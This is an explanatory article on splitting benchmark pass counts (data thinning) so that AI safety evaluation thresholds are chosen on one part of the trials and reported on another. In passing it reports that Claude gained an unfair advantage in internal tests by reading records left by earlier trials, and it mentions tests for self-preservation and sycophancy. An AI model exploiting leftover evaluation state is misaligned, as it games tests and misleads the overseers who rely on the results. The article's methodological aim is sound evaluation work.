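# Splitting Pass Counts to Choose and Report Evaluation Thresholds on a Reused Safety Benchmark

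## What is an evaluation threshold, and how can reusing a benchmark distort it?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to test an AI model for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, or for bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user. The developer runs the model on the tasks, scores each attempt and compares the results with a threshold, a cut-off used to decide what to do next. A model that exceeds it may need stronger security or further testing before release.

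If a developer looks at a model's results before setting the threshold, and then uses the same runs to report how the model did against it, the reported figure will usually be biased towards whatever the developer was looking for. Statisticians can address this kind of problem with data thinning, which splits each observation into independent pieces, one for making the choice and one for checking it. Whether data thinning suits safety benchmarks depends on how those benchmarks produce their numbers.

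### Items, trials and pass counts

An item is one task or prompt in the benchmark, and a trial is one run of one model version on one item. A program, a person or another model grades the trial as a pass or not. A pass is the outcome that the developer is counting, so on a test of harmful behaviour, a pass means the model behaved harmfully. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, uses nearly the same terms, with "task" for item, and explains that one trial is not enough because a model that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next.

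*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), describes the data from any AI evaluation as a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, or a pass rate if the model was run on the item several times. The running example from here on is one row of such a table, for one model version run 10 times on each of 100 items, or 1,000 trials in all. An item's pass count is the number of its 10 trials that passed.

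The usual model for a pass count is the binomial distribution. Suppose the model passes a certain item with probability p on every trial. The chance of exactly x passes in n trials is then

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways of picking which x of the n trials are the passes. The average pass count is np and its variance is np(1 − p). With ten trials and p at 50%, the average is 5 and the variance 2.5, which makes the standard deviation about 1.6 passes. Counts wander a good deal at this size. About a third of such items will show three passes or fewer, or seven or more, although the model is equally good at all of them.

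The formula holds only if the number of trials n is known and fixed, the trials are independent, and the pass probability p is the same for every trial. If a team reruns an item until the model succeeds, n is not fixed and the counts are not binomial. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, trials were not independent because Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials. Trials that share a machine can also fail together when it runs out of memory. The pass probability can vary with computing resources. In Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources, so trials split between those setups would not share one p.

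Different items can have different pass probabilities. A model may pass one item 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the binomial model still describes each item separately.

### Item cut-offs, score cut-offs and pass bars

Three different numbers go by the name of threshold.

An item cut-off is the number of passes a model needs on an item for the item to count as one it can do. For the cybersecurity tests in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. An item cut-off of one makes sense where an attacker can keep trying, but its strictness depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of solving the challenge in ten attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Other uses require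 a pass on every attempt. Anthropic points out that a model that passes 75% of the time gets three passes in a row only about 42% of the time.

A score cut-off applies to each individual trial. It is the grader's score at which the trial counts as a pass, and a developer needs one whenever the grader returns a number instead of a verdict. Bloom, an Anthropic tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour, uses a judge model to score each test run out of ten. In a comparison of 16 models on behaviours such as self-preservation and delusional sycophancy, Anthropic counted a run as showing the behaviour if it scored 7 or more. A cut-off of 6 or 8 could give a different rate from the same transcripts.

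The pass bar is the overall pass rate at which the developer treats the model as having a capability or as failing a safety test. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the 2025 safety report for that model, describes a test of whether the model could do software engineering work that takes a person two to eight hours. Anthropic set the bar at a pass rate above 50% on a set of hard programming problems, averaged over 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below the bar, passing an average of 20.4 out of 45 problems, or 45.3%. Its predecessor Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 43.8% on the 42 problems that Anthropic used at the time.

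An evaluation can apply one of these thresholds to the result of another. Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least once. With that item cut-off, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the company's alert threshold, a pass bar. A stricter item cut-off might have given a lower count from the same attempts.

### Why the same items do double duty

The standard method is to choose a threshold on one set of items and report results on another, but safety benchmarks rarely have enough items to split. Google based its cybersecurity result on 12 hard challenges, supplemented by a newer set of 13 longer ones. To test research ability, it used five of the seven machine learning tasks in RE-Bench, leaving out two that need internet access.

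Good benchmark items take expert labour to produce. The 45 problems in Anthropic's test came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. To build it, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 candidates, with three people labelling each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 500 problems made the final set and that only those 45 would take a developer more than an hour.

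Running the items also takes a lot of time. Google gave its model up to two hours for each attempt at a RE-Bench task and collected 24 runs, or up to 48 hours of agent time per task. Items also need to be kept secret, because they lose much of their value once models can train on them. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its datasets out of developers' reach, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Running more trials of an existing item takes computing time but doesn't require another expert or another item to keep secret, so a developer short of data will often find it easier to add trials than items.

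### How choosing after the fact inflates a result

In the running example, suppose the model's true pass rate is 50% on each of the 100 items. The developer selects the items that the model passed at least 8 times in 10, treats them as mastered, and reports the pass rate on them.

Ten trials at even odds have 1,024 equally likely patterns of passes and failures. Of these, 45 contain eight passes, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten, so the chance that an item qualifies is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. Five or six of the 100 items will probably qualify. Their average pass count is (8 × 45 + 9 × 10 + 10 × 1)/56, or 8.2, so the developer reports 82%. Their true pass rate is still 50%, and ten fresh trials on each item would average five passes. The trials are sound, but the developer selected items with lucky results and then reported those results as skill, which added 32 points.

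The same distortion occurs at the low end. Items with two passes or fewer would show an average pass rate of 18%, and a developer who presented them as tasks the model cannot do would understate a danger.

The distortion is largest when the items are identical. If the model's true pass rate were instead 90% on half of the items and 10% on the rest, nearly all the items with eight or more passes would come from the easy half, and their observed pass rate would average just under 92%, close to the true 90%. The size of the distortion depends on how much of the spread in pass counts is due to luck, which the developer does not know in advance.

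Developers have good reasons for making choices after they see results. Anthropic suggests that tests with high pass rates can "graduate" into a suite that checks for later decline. If luck helped some of them graduate, their scores will tend to be lower on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. In another example from the guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Fixing such faults is reasonable, but a team that looks for them only when a score disappoints will tend to correct errors that lower scores and miss errors that raise them.

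OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Because the problems were chosen for o3's failures, the audit was poorly suited to finding tests so lax that wrong answers pass. OpenAI later screened the whole public part of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged lax tests to be the most common fault in 9.4% of its tasks.

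Fixing the threshold in advance helps, but it removes only one of the choices that can distort the score. Anthropic set its thresholds for Claude Sonnet 4.5 beforehand, but its staff also refined the prompts by studying cases where the model failed. If those cases came from the same items as the final score, the score is partly a result of fitting the prompts to those items.

### Two faults that share the name contamination

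People also use "contamination" to mean the leakage of benchmark items or their answers into a model's training data. OpenAI tested for this on SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

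Unlike leakage, which changes the model, choosing a threshold after seeing the results changes only what the developer reports. It would do so even on a benchmark that no model had trained on. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, accordingly lists "splits & holdouts" separately from contamination.

Trial splitting divides each item's ten trials into a tuning part, which the developer uses to choose the threshold, and a reporting part, used only to measure the model against that threshold. This addresses distortion from the developer's choices but not from leakage. Suppose a leaked answer raises a model's pass probability on an item from 30% to 80%. That increase applies to all ten trials, so both parts reflect it however the developer divides them. Agreement between the two parts is therefore not evidence that a benchmark is free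 of leakage.

### What the pass rate is a claim about

A pass rate of 50% on 100 items can support two different claims. The fixed-benchmark claim is about the model's true pass rate on those 100 items only, while the new-items claim is about its pass rate on the wider population of tasks they supposedly come from. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in a NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, where they call the two rates benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

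The two claims carry different margins of error. The model in the earlier example passes half the items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of its overall pass rate on these particular items (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is just under 1 percentage point. For the new-items claim, it is about 4 points, because another draw of 100 items could well contain 55 easy ones and 45 hard ones, which alone would raise the true rate from 50% to 54%. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

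The difference between performance on a fixed benchmark and performance on similar problems also matters for safety decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.7 points below its 50% threshold. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the 450 trials as independent, gives a standard error of at most 2.3 points for the pass rate on the benchmark's 45 problems, so the model's true rate on them was probably below 50%. For similar problems in general, the standard error could be as high as 7.4 points, depending on how much the problems differ in difficulty, and a true rate above 50% would not be surprising. More trials on the same 45 problems would shrink the first error towards zero, but if the problems differ much in difficulty, only adding more problems can greatly reduce the second.

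## How can one pass count be split into two independent counts?

Trial splitting needs two pass counts for each item, one for tuning and one for reporting, but a developer may have only a total, such as 7 passes in 10 trials, without knowing which trials passed. A short random procedure can split that total into two counts that behave like the results of two separate runs of five trials.

Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, gave the procedure as one case of data thinning. Their version splits an observation into independent parts that add up to the original. They write r for the number of trials, which was n in the binomial formula above. Their method applies to families of distributions in which the sum of two independent members is also a member. Binomial counts with the same pass probability qualify, since the passes in five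 trials plus the passes in five more are the passes in ten.

For a pass count, the steps are:

1. Choose the sizes of the two parts, r₁ and r₂, so that they add up to r.
2. Given x passes in total, draw the first part's count X₁ at random, using the probabilities P(X₁ = a | X = x) = C(r₁, a) · C(r₂, x − a) / C(r, x).
3. Put the remaining passes in the second part, so that X₂ = x − X₁.

The formula in step 2 is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many marked cards turn up in a hand dealt from a shuffled pack. Here the pack has r cards, x of them marked as passes, and the hand has r₁ cards.

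Suppose a developer splits 7 passes in 10 trials into two parts of five trials each. The first part must contain at least two passes, because there are only three failures. The formula gives probabilities of 1/12, 5/12, 5/12 and 1/12 that it contains 2, 3, 4 or 5 passes, respectively. If the draw is 4, the developer records 4 passes in 5 for the tuning part and 3 in 5 for the reporting part.

### Why the parts are independent

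Suppose the original count is binomial with pass probability p. The chance of a passes in the first part and b in the second is the chance of a + b passes in total, times the chance that the draw divides them that way:

P(X₁ = a, X₂ = b) = C(r, a + b) · p^(a + b) · (1 − p)^(r − a − b) × C(r₁, a) · C(r₂, b) / C(r, a + b)

The two C(r, a + b) terms cancel. Since r = r₁ + r₂, the rest separates into two factors:

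[C(r₁, a) · p^a · (1 − p)^(r₁ − a)] × [C(r₂, b) · p^b · (1 − p)^(r₂ − b)]

The first bracket is the binomial formula for r₁ trials, and the second is the same formula for r₂ trials. The joint probability is the product of the two, so the counts are independent, and both have the original pass probability p.

The developer does not need to know p, because the draw does not use it. *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works. Every arrangement of 7 passes and 3 failures has the same probability, p⁷(1 − p)³. Once the total is known, the order of the results therefore gives no further information about p (the total is a "sufficient statistic"), so a randomly generated order works as well as the real one.

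The two counts can be independent even though they must add up to the total. If an item has 7 passes and 2 are in the first part, the other 5 must be in the second, so for a fixed total, a higher count in one part means a lower count in the other. But the total varies from one set of ten trials to another, and when it is high, both parts tend to be high. If e is the share of trials in the first part, r is the number of trials and p is the pass rate, the varying total adds e(1 − e) · r · p(1 − p) to the covariance of the two counts, and the trade-off subtracts the same amount. For ten trials, an even split and a 50% pass rate, that amount is 0.625.

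A developer who has seen that an item passed 7 times in total can subtract its tuning count to get its reporting count. The independence is useful only if the developer chooses the threshold using only the tuning counts, so it is safest to have a script split the counts before anyone looks at the totals.

### Several parts and graded scores

The same method gives any number of parts. With sizes r₁, r₂, … r_M adding up to r, the chance of dividing x passes into a₁, a₂, … a_M is

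C(r₁, a₁) · C(r₂, a₂) · … · C(r_M, a_M) / C(r, x)

This is the multivariate hypergeometric distribution, and the resulting counts are mutually independent. For example, if 10 trials with 7 passes are split into parts of four, three and three trials, the parts have 3, 2 and 2 passes with probability 4 × 3 × 3/120, or 30%. A developer can get the same result in stages, by splitting off the first part and then splitting the remainder.

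Graded scores can be split in a similar way. Suppose a grader marks ten trials and records 2 failures, 3 partial successes and 5 full successes. If the trials are independent and the chance of each grade stays the same, the three counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. To make a part of five trials, the developer draws five of the ten grades at random without replacement. The chance of drawing 1 failure, 1 partial success and 3 full successes is 2 × 3 × 10/252, or about 24%.

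A judge model's scores out of ten can also be treated as grades. The developer has to split them before applying a score cut-off, and needs the number of trials at each score, not just an average or a count of trials that scored 7 or more.

### How much information each part holds

Splitting leaves fewer trials for each purpose, and we can measure the loss using Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. An estimate with no systematic error has a variance of at least 1 divided by the Fisher information, so doubling the information halves that minimum. For the pass probability p, r trials provide Fisher information of r/(p(1 − p)).

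Neufeld and colleagues prove that a part with a given share of the trials holds exactly that share of the information about p. They start with M parts that have equal numbers of trials. Thinning adds no information about p, because the draw does not use p, and loses none, because the parts sum to the original count. Since the parts are independent, their information adds up to the total, and since they are equal, each holds 1/M of it. Combining several of these parts gives the result for unequal shares.

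In the running example, suppose the true pass rate is 50% on every item. The overall rate estimated from all 1,000 trials has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the developer keeps five trials per item for the reporting part, the standard error of that part's estimate is 2.2 points. If the developer keeps only two, it rises to 3.5 points, while the tuning part's standard error falls to 1.8.

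The best share of trials to use for fitting depends on the task. Neufeld and colleagues simulated tables of 250 rows and 100 columns, where each cell was a binomial count from 100 trials. They built the pass probabilities from ten underlying patterns and tried to recover that number from the counts. When they fitted and checked on the same data, the fit seemed to improve with every pattern they added, so they could not use it to choose the number of patterns. Thinning with 80% of the trials for fitting gave the right number on average over 2,000 simulated tables. Thinning with 50% did not, because the fitting part held too little information to show the weakest patterns. Splitting the counts into five parts, then fitting on four and checking on the fifth in turn, found the right number more often than a single 80/20 split.

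Trial splitting also takes the same share of information from every item, which item splitting does not. Neufeld and colleagues tested the equivalent choice in a regression with 42 observations, one of which held most of the information. Assigning whole observations to one side or the other left one side with very little information, and thinning did better. With 100 similar observations, the two methods performed almost identically.

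### With a trial log, deal the trials

A developer who has kept the result of every trial can randomly split the ten trials into two groups of five instead of using the formula. There are 252 ways to choose the first group. If seven of the ten trials passed, 21 of those choices put two passes in the first group, 105 put three, 105 put four and 21 put five. The probabilities are therefore 1/12, 5/12, 5/12 and 1/12, the same as the formula gives. Dharamshi and colleagues show that ordinary random splitting of a sample is a special case of thinning in this sense.

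A log of individual trials is more useful than the total because a developer can use it to check whether failures came in clusters, as they might if several trials shared a faulty machine. Dealing the logged trials into two piles also keeps each transcript attached to its result, so anyone reading transcripts to refine a prompt can read only those in the tuning pile.

If the trials are independent with a constant pass probability, putting the first five in one group and the last five in the other works too. Random assignment is safer, because a fault that starts halfway through the run would otherwise affect only one group. It also lets a developer repeat the split to see how much a finding depends on it. Dharamshi and colleagues did this 100 times with a study of changes in Irish wind speeds. But reporting the most flattering of many splits brings back the original problem, so it makes sense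 to fix the random seed in advance.

### The coin-toss error

Assigning each pass to one of two parts by coin toss does not split a pass count into independent counts. The method works for Poisson counts, which, unlike pass counts, have no fixed maximum.

The mistake is easy to make because many people who work with gene counts use "binomial thinning" to mean the coin toss, as Neufeld, Popp and colleagues (2023) do in *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. For a pass count, which is itself binomial, the phrase naturally suggests the card-dealing method. Someone who looks up binomial thinning and copies the code may well get the wrong procedure.

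For 7 passes in 10 trials, the two methods give the first part the following chances:

| Passes in the first part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing five trials | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Tossing a coin for each pass | 0.8% | 5.5% | 16.4% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 16.4% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

One time in eight, the coin flips put six or seven passes in one part, which is impossible if each part has five trials. The coin flips divide only the passes, but the failures also take up trials.

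More generally, the coin toss gives the two parts a covariance of e(1 − e) times the difference between the count's variance and its mean. For a Poisson count the variance equals the mean, so the covariance is zero. Gene counts are often more variable than that, and the parts then have a positive covariance, which is why Neufeld and colleagues developed a different split for them. A binomial count is less variable. Its mean is rp and its variance is rp(1 − p), so the covariance is

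−r · e(1 − e) · p²

With an even split, this makes the correlation between the parts −p/(2 − p). The correlation is about −0.01 for an item the model passes 2% of the time, which is harmless, but about −0.33 at a 50% pass rate and −0.82 at 90%. It reaches −1 for an item the model always passes, because all ten trials pass and each extra pass assigned to one part leaves one fewer for the other.

*Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives the distribution of the second part once the first is known, which is equivalent to a binomial count with r − X₁ trials and a pass probability of (1 − e)p/(1 − ep). Suppose every item in the running example has a true pass rate of 50% and the developer picks out the items with five passes in the first part. After an even coin-toss split, their second parts would average (10 − 5)/3, or 1.7 passes, which is a pass rate of 33% over five trials.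 A correct split would give an average of 2.5 passes, or 50%. On a test of a dangerous ability, the coin-toss split would make the model look safer than it is on the items where it had seemed most capable.

### What the split requires

The developer must know the number of trials, because the draw depends on the number of failures as well as passes. A record of "7 passes" alone is not enough, nor is a pass rate of 70% alone, which could mean 7 in 10 or 14 in 20.

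A wrong value of r makes the parts dependent. Suppose a team scheduled 20 trials of an item but only 10 finished, and an analyst splits the pass count evenly as if all 20 had finished. For an item with a 50% pass rate, the correlation between the parts is then about −0.21. As the assumed number of trials grows, the procedure approaches the coin toss. Assuming too few trials makes the correlation positive, so luck in the tuning part tends to show up again in the reporting part. Neufeld and colleagues derive the dependence caused by a wrong value for several other distributions.

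If the developer can legitimately leave out crashed trials, they can split each item's pass count using the number of trials that finished. If nobody knows that number, there is no established way to get independent parts. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, list the binomial with both the number of trials and the success probability unknown as a case that no one had yet considered.

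Each part must also have a whole number of trials, because a binomial count requires one. Ten trials allow shares of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Nine trials can't be split evenly, so the closest split is five and four. Items can have different numbers of trials, as long as the developer splits each item's pass count using that item's number of trials.

### Why a single trial cannot be split

The method fails when each item has only one trial, because a single trial can't be divided between the two parts, so one part would be empty.

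No method can split a single pass or failure into two independent counts that add up to it and both hold information. To hold information, each count must be able to take at least two values. Call these a < a′ for one count and b < b′ for the other. Because the counts are independent, every combination can occur, so their sum can be a + b, a′ + b or a′ + b′. These are three different numbers, but a single trial has only two possible results, 0 and 1.

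Combining the parts in some way other than adding them doesn't work either. Dharamshi and colleagues prove that, for a family of distributions that includes the single yes/no trial, any function that recovers the original from independent parts must be a sum of one term from each part. The same contradiction therefore applies. The result also covers a single trial with several possible grades.

A developer who has run each item once can still use item splitting, which assigns each item to one of the two parts. Running each item a second time would allow trial splitting, but with only one trial per item in each part.

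### What data fission offers instead

Data fission, the method of Leiner and colleagues, also splits an observation into two pieces that together recover the original, but the pieces may be dependent if the analyst knows how the distribution of the second depends on the first. The coin toss for pass counts is one of their examples, and it is valid if the analyst uses that known relationship rather than treating the pieces as independent.

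For a single trial, their method adds noise by flipping the result, from pass to failure or the reverse, with a known probability such as 20%. The analyst uses the noisy result to make choices, then reports using the true result, with a correction for what the noisy one already revealed. A noisy pass multiplies the odds that the true result is a pass by four (80% divided by 20%), and a noisy failure divides them by four.

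Suppose the model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 items, and the developer runs each item once and selects those with a noisy pass. About 50 items will qualify, and about 80% of them will have truly passed. Reporting 80% would overstate the pass rate. The correction divides the odds of 4 to 1 by four, giving even odds, or the correct 50%. With this much noise, the noisy results contain 36% of the information about the pass rate and the true results the other 64%.

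In their 2024 discussion, Neufeld and colleagues tested the correction on 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 yes/no outcomes and 50 possible predictors, none of which had any effect. They first followed Leiner and colleagues' procedure for such data, choosing predictors using the noisy outcomes and then fitting an ordinary model to the true ones. This produced too many false findings. Adding the known change in the odds to the model fixed the problem. In further simulations with three real effects, the corrected confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

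Unlike thinning, the correction relies on a statistical model of how pass probabilities vary between items, which is a weakness for a benchmark. In the earlier example, the model being evaluated passes half the items 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. About 80% of the items with a noisy pass will again have truly passed, and the correction will again give 50%. But the true pass rate on the selected items is 69%, because the noisy passes come mostly from easy items. One trial per item cannot distinguish this benchmark from one where every item has a 50% pass rate.

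Neufeld and colleagues recommend an independent split over a dependent one when an independent split exists. They prove that if both methods put the same amount of information in the first part, the second part of the independent split gives estimates that are at least as precise on average. Pass counts from two or more trials can be split independently, so a developer with repeated trials has little reason to use data fission.

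## How is a threshold chosen on one part and reported on the other?

Once every item has two independent pass counts, a developer can use one to make choices and keep the other for measuring the result. In the running example of 100 items with 10 trials each, the procedure for an item cut-off is:

1. Deal each item's ten trials into a tuning part of five and a reporting part of five.
2. Using only the tuning counts, choose a cut-off and list the items that meet it.
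3. Report the pass rate of the listed items on their reporting trials.

The developer can choose the threshold by using a formula, looking at a chart or discussing it, as long as nobody involved has seen the reporting counts.

Suppose the developer wants a list of mastered items and takes the lowest cut-off at which the listed items pass at least 80% of their tuning trials. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that the model's true pass rate is 50% on every item, so no item belongs on the list. On average, the three highest cut-offs would give these results:

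| Cut-off | Items listed | Pass rate, tuning part | Pass rate, reporting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 69% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 19 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 100% | 50% |

The developer chooses a threshold of 4 of 5 and reports a pass rate of about 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Choosing and reporting on the same ten trials gave 82%. The 32-point error disappears because an item's luck in the tuning part does not affect its reporting trials.

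Real differences between items appear in both parts of the split. If the true pass rate is 90% on half of the items and 10% on the rest, about 46 items meet a cut-off of 4 passes in 5 tuning trials, nearly all of them from the easier half. These items pass 93% of their tuning trials and 90% of their reporting trials, so the reported figure matches their true pass rate.

The reporting figure is an average over the list. Five trials give little information about any single item, so a list with a 90% pass rate may still include a few items that the model usually fails.

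Choosing the list on the tuning part and then reporting all ten trials leaves half of the error that the tuning part alone would give. In the all-50% example, the listed items average 4.2 passes out of five in the tuning part and 2.5 out of five in the reporting part, so their pass rate over all ten trials is 67% instead of the true 50%.

Item splitting doesn't solve this problem. A developer could choose the cut-off on 50 items and apply it to the other 50, but would have to use the second 50 items' results to list which of them are mastered. If the developer then reports the same results, a cut-off of 8 of 10 again gives 82%. Neufeld and colleagues point out more generally that splitting whole observations does not work when the conclusions concern particular observations.

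The procedure for a pass bar is similar. Suppose a developer sets the bar one point above the model's overall pass rate on the tuning part. The model necessarily falls below the bar on those trials, but on the reporting part it would exceed the bar more than a third of the time if its true pass rate were 50% on every item.

### Checking a score cut-off against human labels

To choose a score cut-off, a developer usually compares the grader with human judgement. People mark each transcript in a sample as a pass or a failure, and the developer looks for the cut-off at which the grader agrees with them most often. This requires assigning individual trials to the two parts, because each score must stay with its label.

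In the running example, people might label one tuning trial and one reporting trial for each item. The developer picks the cut-off that agrees best with the 100 tuning labels, then reports how well that cut-off agrees with the 100 reporting labels. The developer also applies it to all 500 reporting trials to get the model's pass rate.

Choosing the best cut-off on the tuning labels can make even a worthless grader look better than chance. Suppose the grader gives each score from 1 to 10 equally often, regardless of what happened in the transcript, and people mark half of the transcripts as passes. Each of the 11 possible cut-offs, from passing every transcript to passing none, then has a true agreement rate of 50%. The cut-off that best matches the tuning labels will, on average, agree with about 56% of them but only 50% of the reporting labels.

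That 6-point error is much smaller than the one from selecting items, because neighbouring score cut-offs classify most trials the same way. This leaves few distinct options, whereas selecting items involves 100 separate decisions. More labels also reduce the error. With 500 tuning labels, the worthless grader's best agreement would average about 53%.

Splitting can't correct a badly motivated choice. If a developer picks a cut-off of 9 because it makes harmful behaviour look rare, harmful behaviour will look about equally rare in the reporting part. The reported pass rate will be accurate, but for an unreasonably strict definition of harm. The human labels guard against this because they would reveal cases that people counted as harmful and the grader missed.

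A grader may also misjudge an item the same way on every trial. Both parts would then contain the same mistake, so the agreement rate applies to these 100 items and may not hold for new ones.

### Cross-validation over five folds

An even split leaves only half of the trials for choosing the threshold. Cross-validation uses every trial for both choosing and measuring, in different rounds. The developer divides each item's ten trials into five folds of two, sets one fold aside, chooses the threshold using the other eight trials, and measures the result on the two set aside. The developer repeats this for each fold and averages the five results.

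The result may be a pass rate or a loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits. If the loss is based on counts, the count from the part used for choosing must be rescaled because the two parts have different numbers of trials. Suppose an item passes 6 of the 8 trials used for choosing and 1 of the 2 set aside. The prediction for two trials is 6 × 2/8, or 1.5 passes, so the squared error is 0.25. Comparing 6 directly with 1 would give a squared error of 25, mostly because of the difference in the number of trials.

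Neufeld and colleagues give the general rescaling factor as e/(1 − e), where e is the share of trials set aside. In their simulation with pass counts, they avoided rescaling by estimating pass probabilities from one part and calculating how likely the other part's counts were under those probabilities.

In the all-50% example, suppose the rule is to list items with at least 6 passes in 8. Each fold then lists about 14 items. These items pass 78% of the trials used to choose them and, on average, 50% of the trials set aside, so the average over the five folds is about 50%, the correct value.

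This average describes the rule for making lists, because each fold has its own list and none of the five is final. If the developer wants a single list and keeps only the items that qualified in all five folds, it will contain exactly the items with at least eight passes in ten. The trials set aside for these items across the five folds are all ten of their trials, so the developer would report 82% again. The five-fold average avoids this error because it also includes other items. For instance, an item with six passes in ten makes a fold's list only when both of the trials set aside were failures.

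Cross-validation is therefore good for comparing selection rules, such as a strict one and a lenient one. To report on a final list, the developer needs trials that were not used to compare the rules or to produce the list. For example, the developer can reserve two of each item's ten trials for the report and cross-validate on the other eight in four folds of two. After settling on a rule, the developer applies it to all eight trials to produce the final list, then uses the two reserved trials to report on that list.

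The five results are also not independent, although the folds are. Any two choices share six of their eight trials per item, and each trial used to measure one choice is also used to make the other four. Dividing the spread of the five results by the square root of five, as if they were independent, can give the wrong margin of error.

### Why a cut-off does not scale with the number of trials

An average pass rate has the same expected value whether an item has five trials or ten. The chance of meeting a cut-off does not, even if the developer adjusts the cut-off in proportion:

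| True pass rate | At least 5 of 10 | At least 6 of 10 | At least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 37.7% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 96.7% | 94.2% |

A developer who has defined "can do" as 5 passes in 10 might use 3 in 5 for each part, since half of five isn't a whole number. An item with a 20% pass rate would then qualify 5.8% of the time instead of 3.3%. Cut-offs of 3 in 5 and 6 in 10 both require 60%, but the same item qualifies nine times as often with 3 in 5, because chance affects the result more when there are fewer trials. The 3-in-5 cut-off also rejects more of the items that the model passes 80% of the time.

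The number of items that meet a cut-off in a five-trial part is therefore not an estimate of how many would meet it in ten trials. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the pass rate of the listed items, as in the procedure above. If an official rule specifies ten trials, the reporting part needs ten trials per item, in addition to the tuning trials.

The problem is especially severe for pass@k, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, write it for a single item as

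pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of passing on one attempt. This is an item cut-off of one pass in k trials, the rule that Google used for its hacking challenges. With a 20% chance per attempt, pass@5 is 67% and pass@10 is 89%. A developer who counts the items with at least one pass in a five-trial reporting part, and calls the result pass@10, will make the model look less capable than it is.

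There is an exact way to estimate pass@k from more than k trials. If an item has s passes in b trials, the estimate is

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

which is the chance that k trials drawn at random from the b include at least one pass. An item with one pass in five trials has an estimated pass@3 of 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The formula has no systematic error, but it requires b to be at least k, so five reporting trials can't give pass@10.

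Putting the observed pass rate into the first formula doesn't solve the problem. An item with a true rate of 20% has no passes in five trials about a third of the time, and the formula then gives a pass@10 of zero. Over many repetitions the estimate averages 63%, well below the true 89%.

Kazdan and colleagues get around the limit by assuming that the items' pass probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to all the pass counts together, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it to estimate pass@k for any k. They tested this on harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming contests, using 10,000 trials in total for each set to predict the results of 10,000 trials per problem. Their estimates were far closer to the true values than those of earlier methods. A developer could fit such a curve to the reporting counts, but the estimate's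 accuracy would depend on the curve being right near zero, where five trials per item provide very little information.

They also recommend giving each new trial to the item with the fewest successes so far. This makes the forecast more efficient, but it also makes the number of trials on an item depend on its results, so a developer who plans to split the pass counts should not collect them this way.

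### How much the random split matters

Two developers with the same 1,000 results can split them differently and report different figures. In the all-50% example, the overall pass rate on the reporting part typically differs by 1.6 points between splits. The figure for the listed items differs by about 4 points, because the list changes too.

The standard error of 5 points given earlier includes this variation if the developer makes one split and keeps it. The split depends on the seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. A developer who tries 20 seeds and keeps the one with the highest pass rate for the listed items will report roughly 57% instead of 50%. Each of the 20 splits is valid on its own, but the reported rate is too high because the developer used the reporting results to choose among them.

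Fixing the seed in advance prevents this and lets anyone with the trial log repeat the split and check the figure. The figure still depends on that one arbitrary split.

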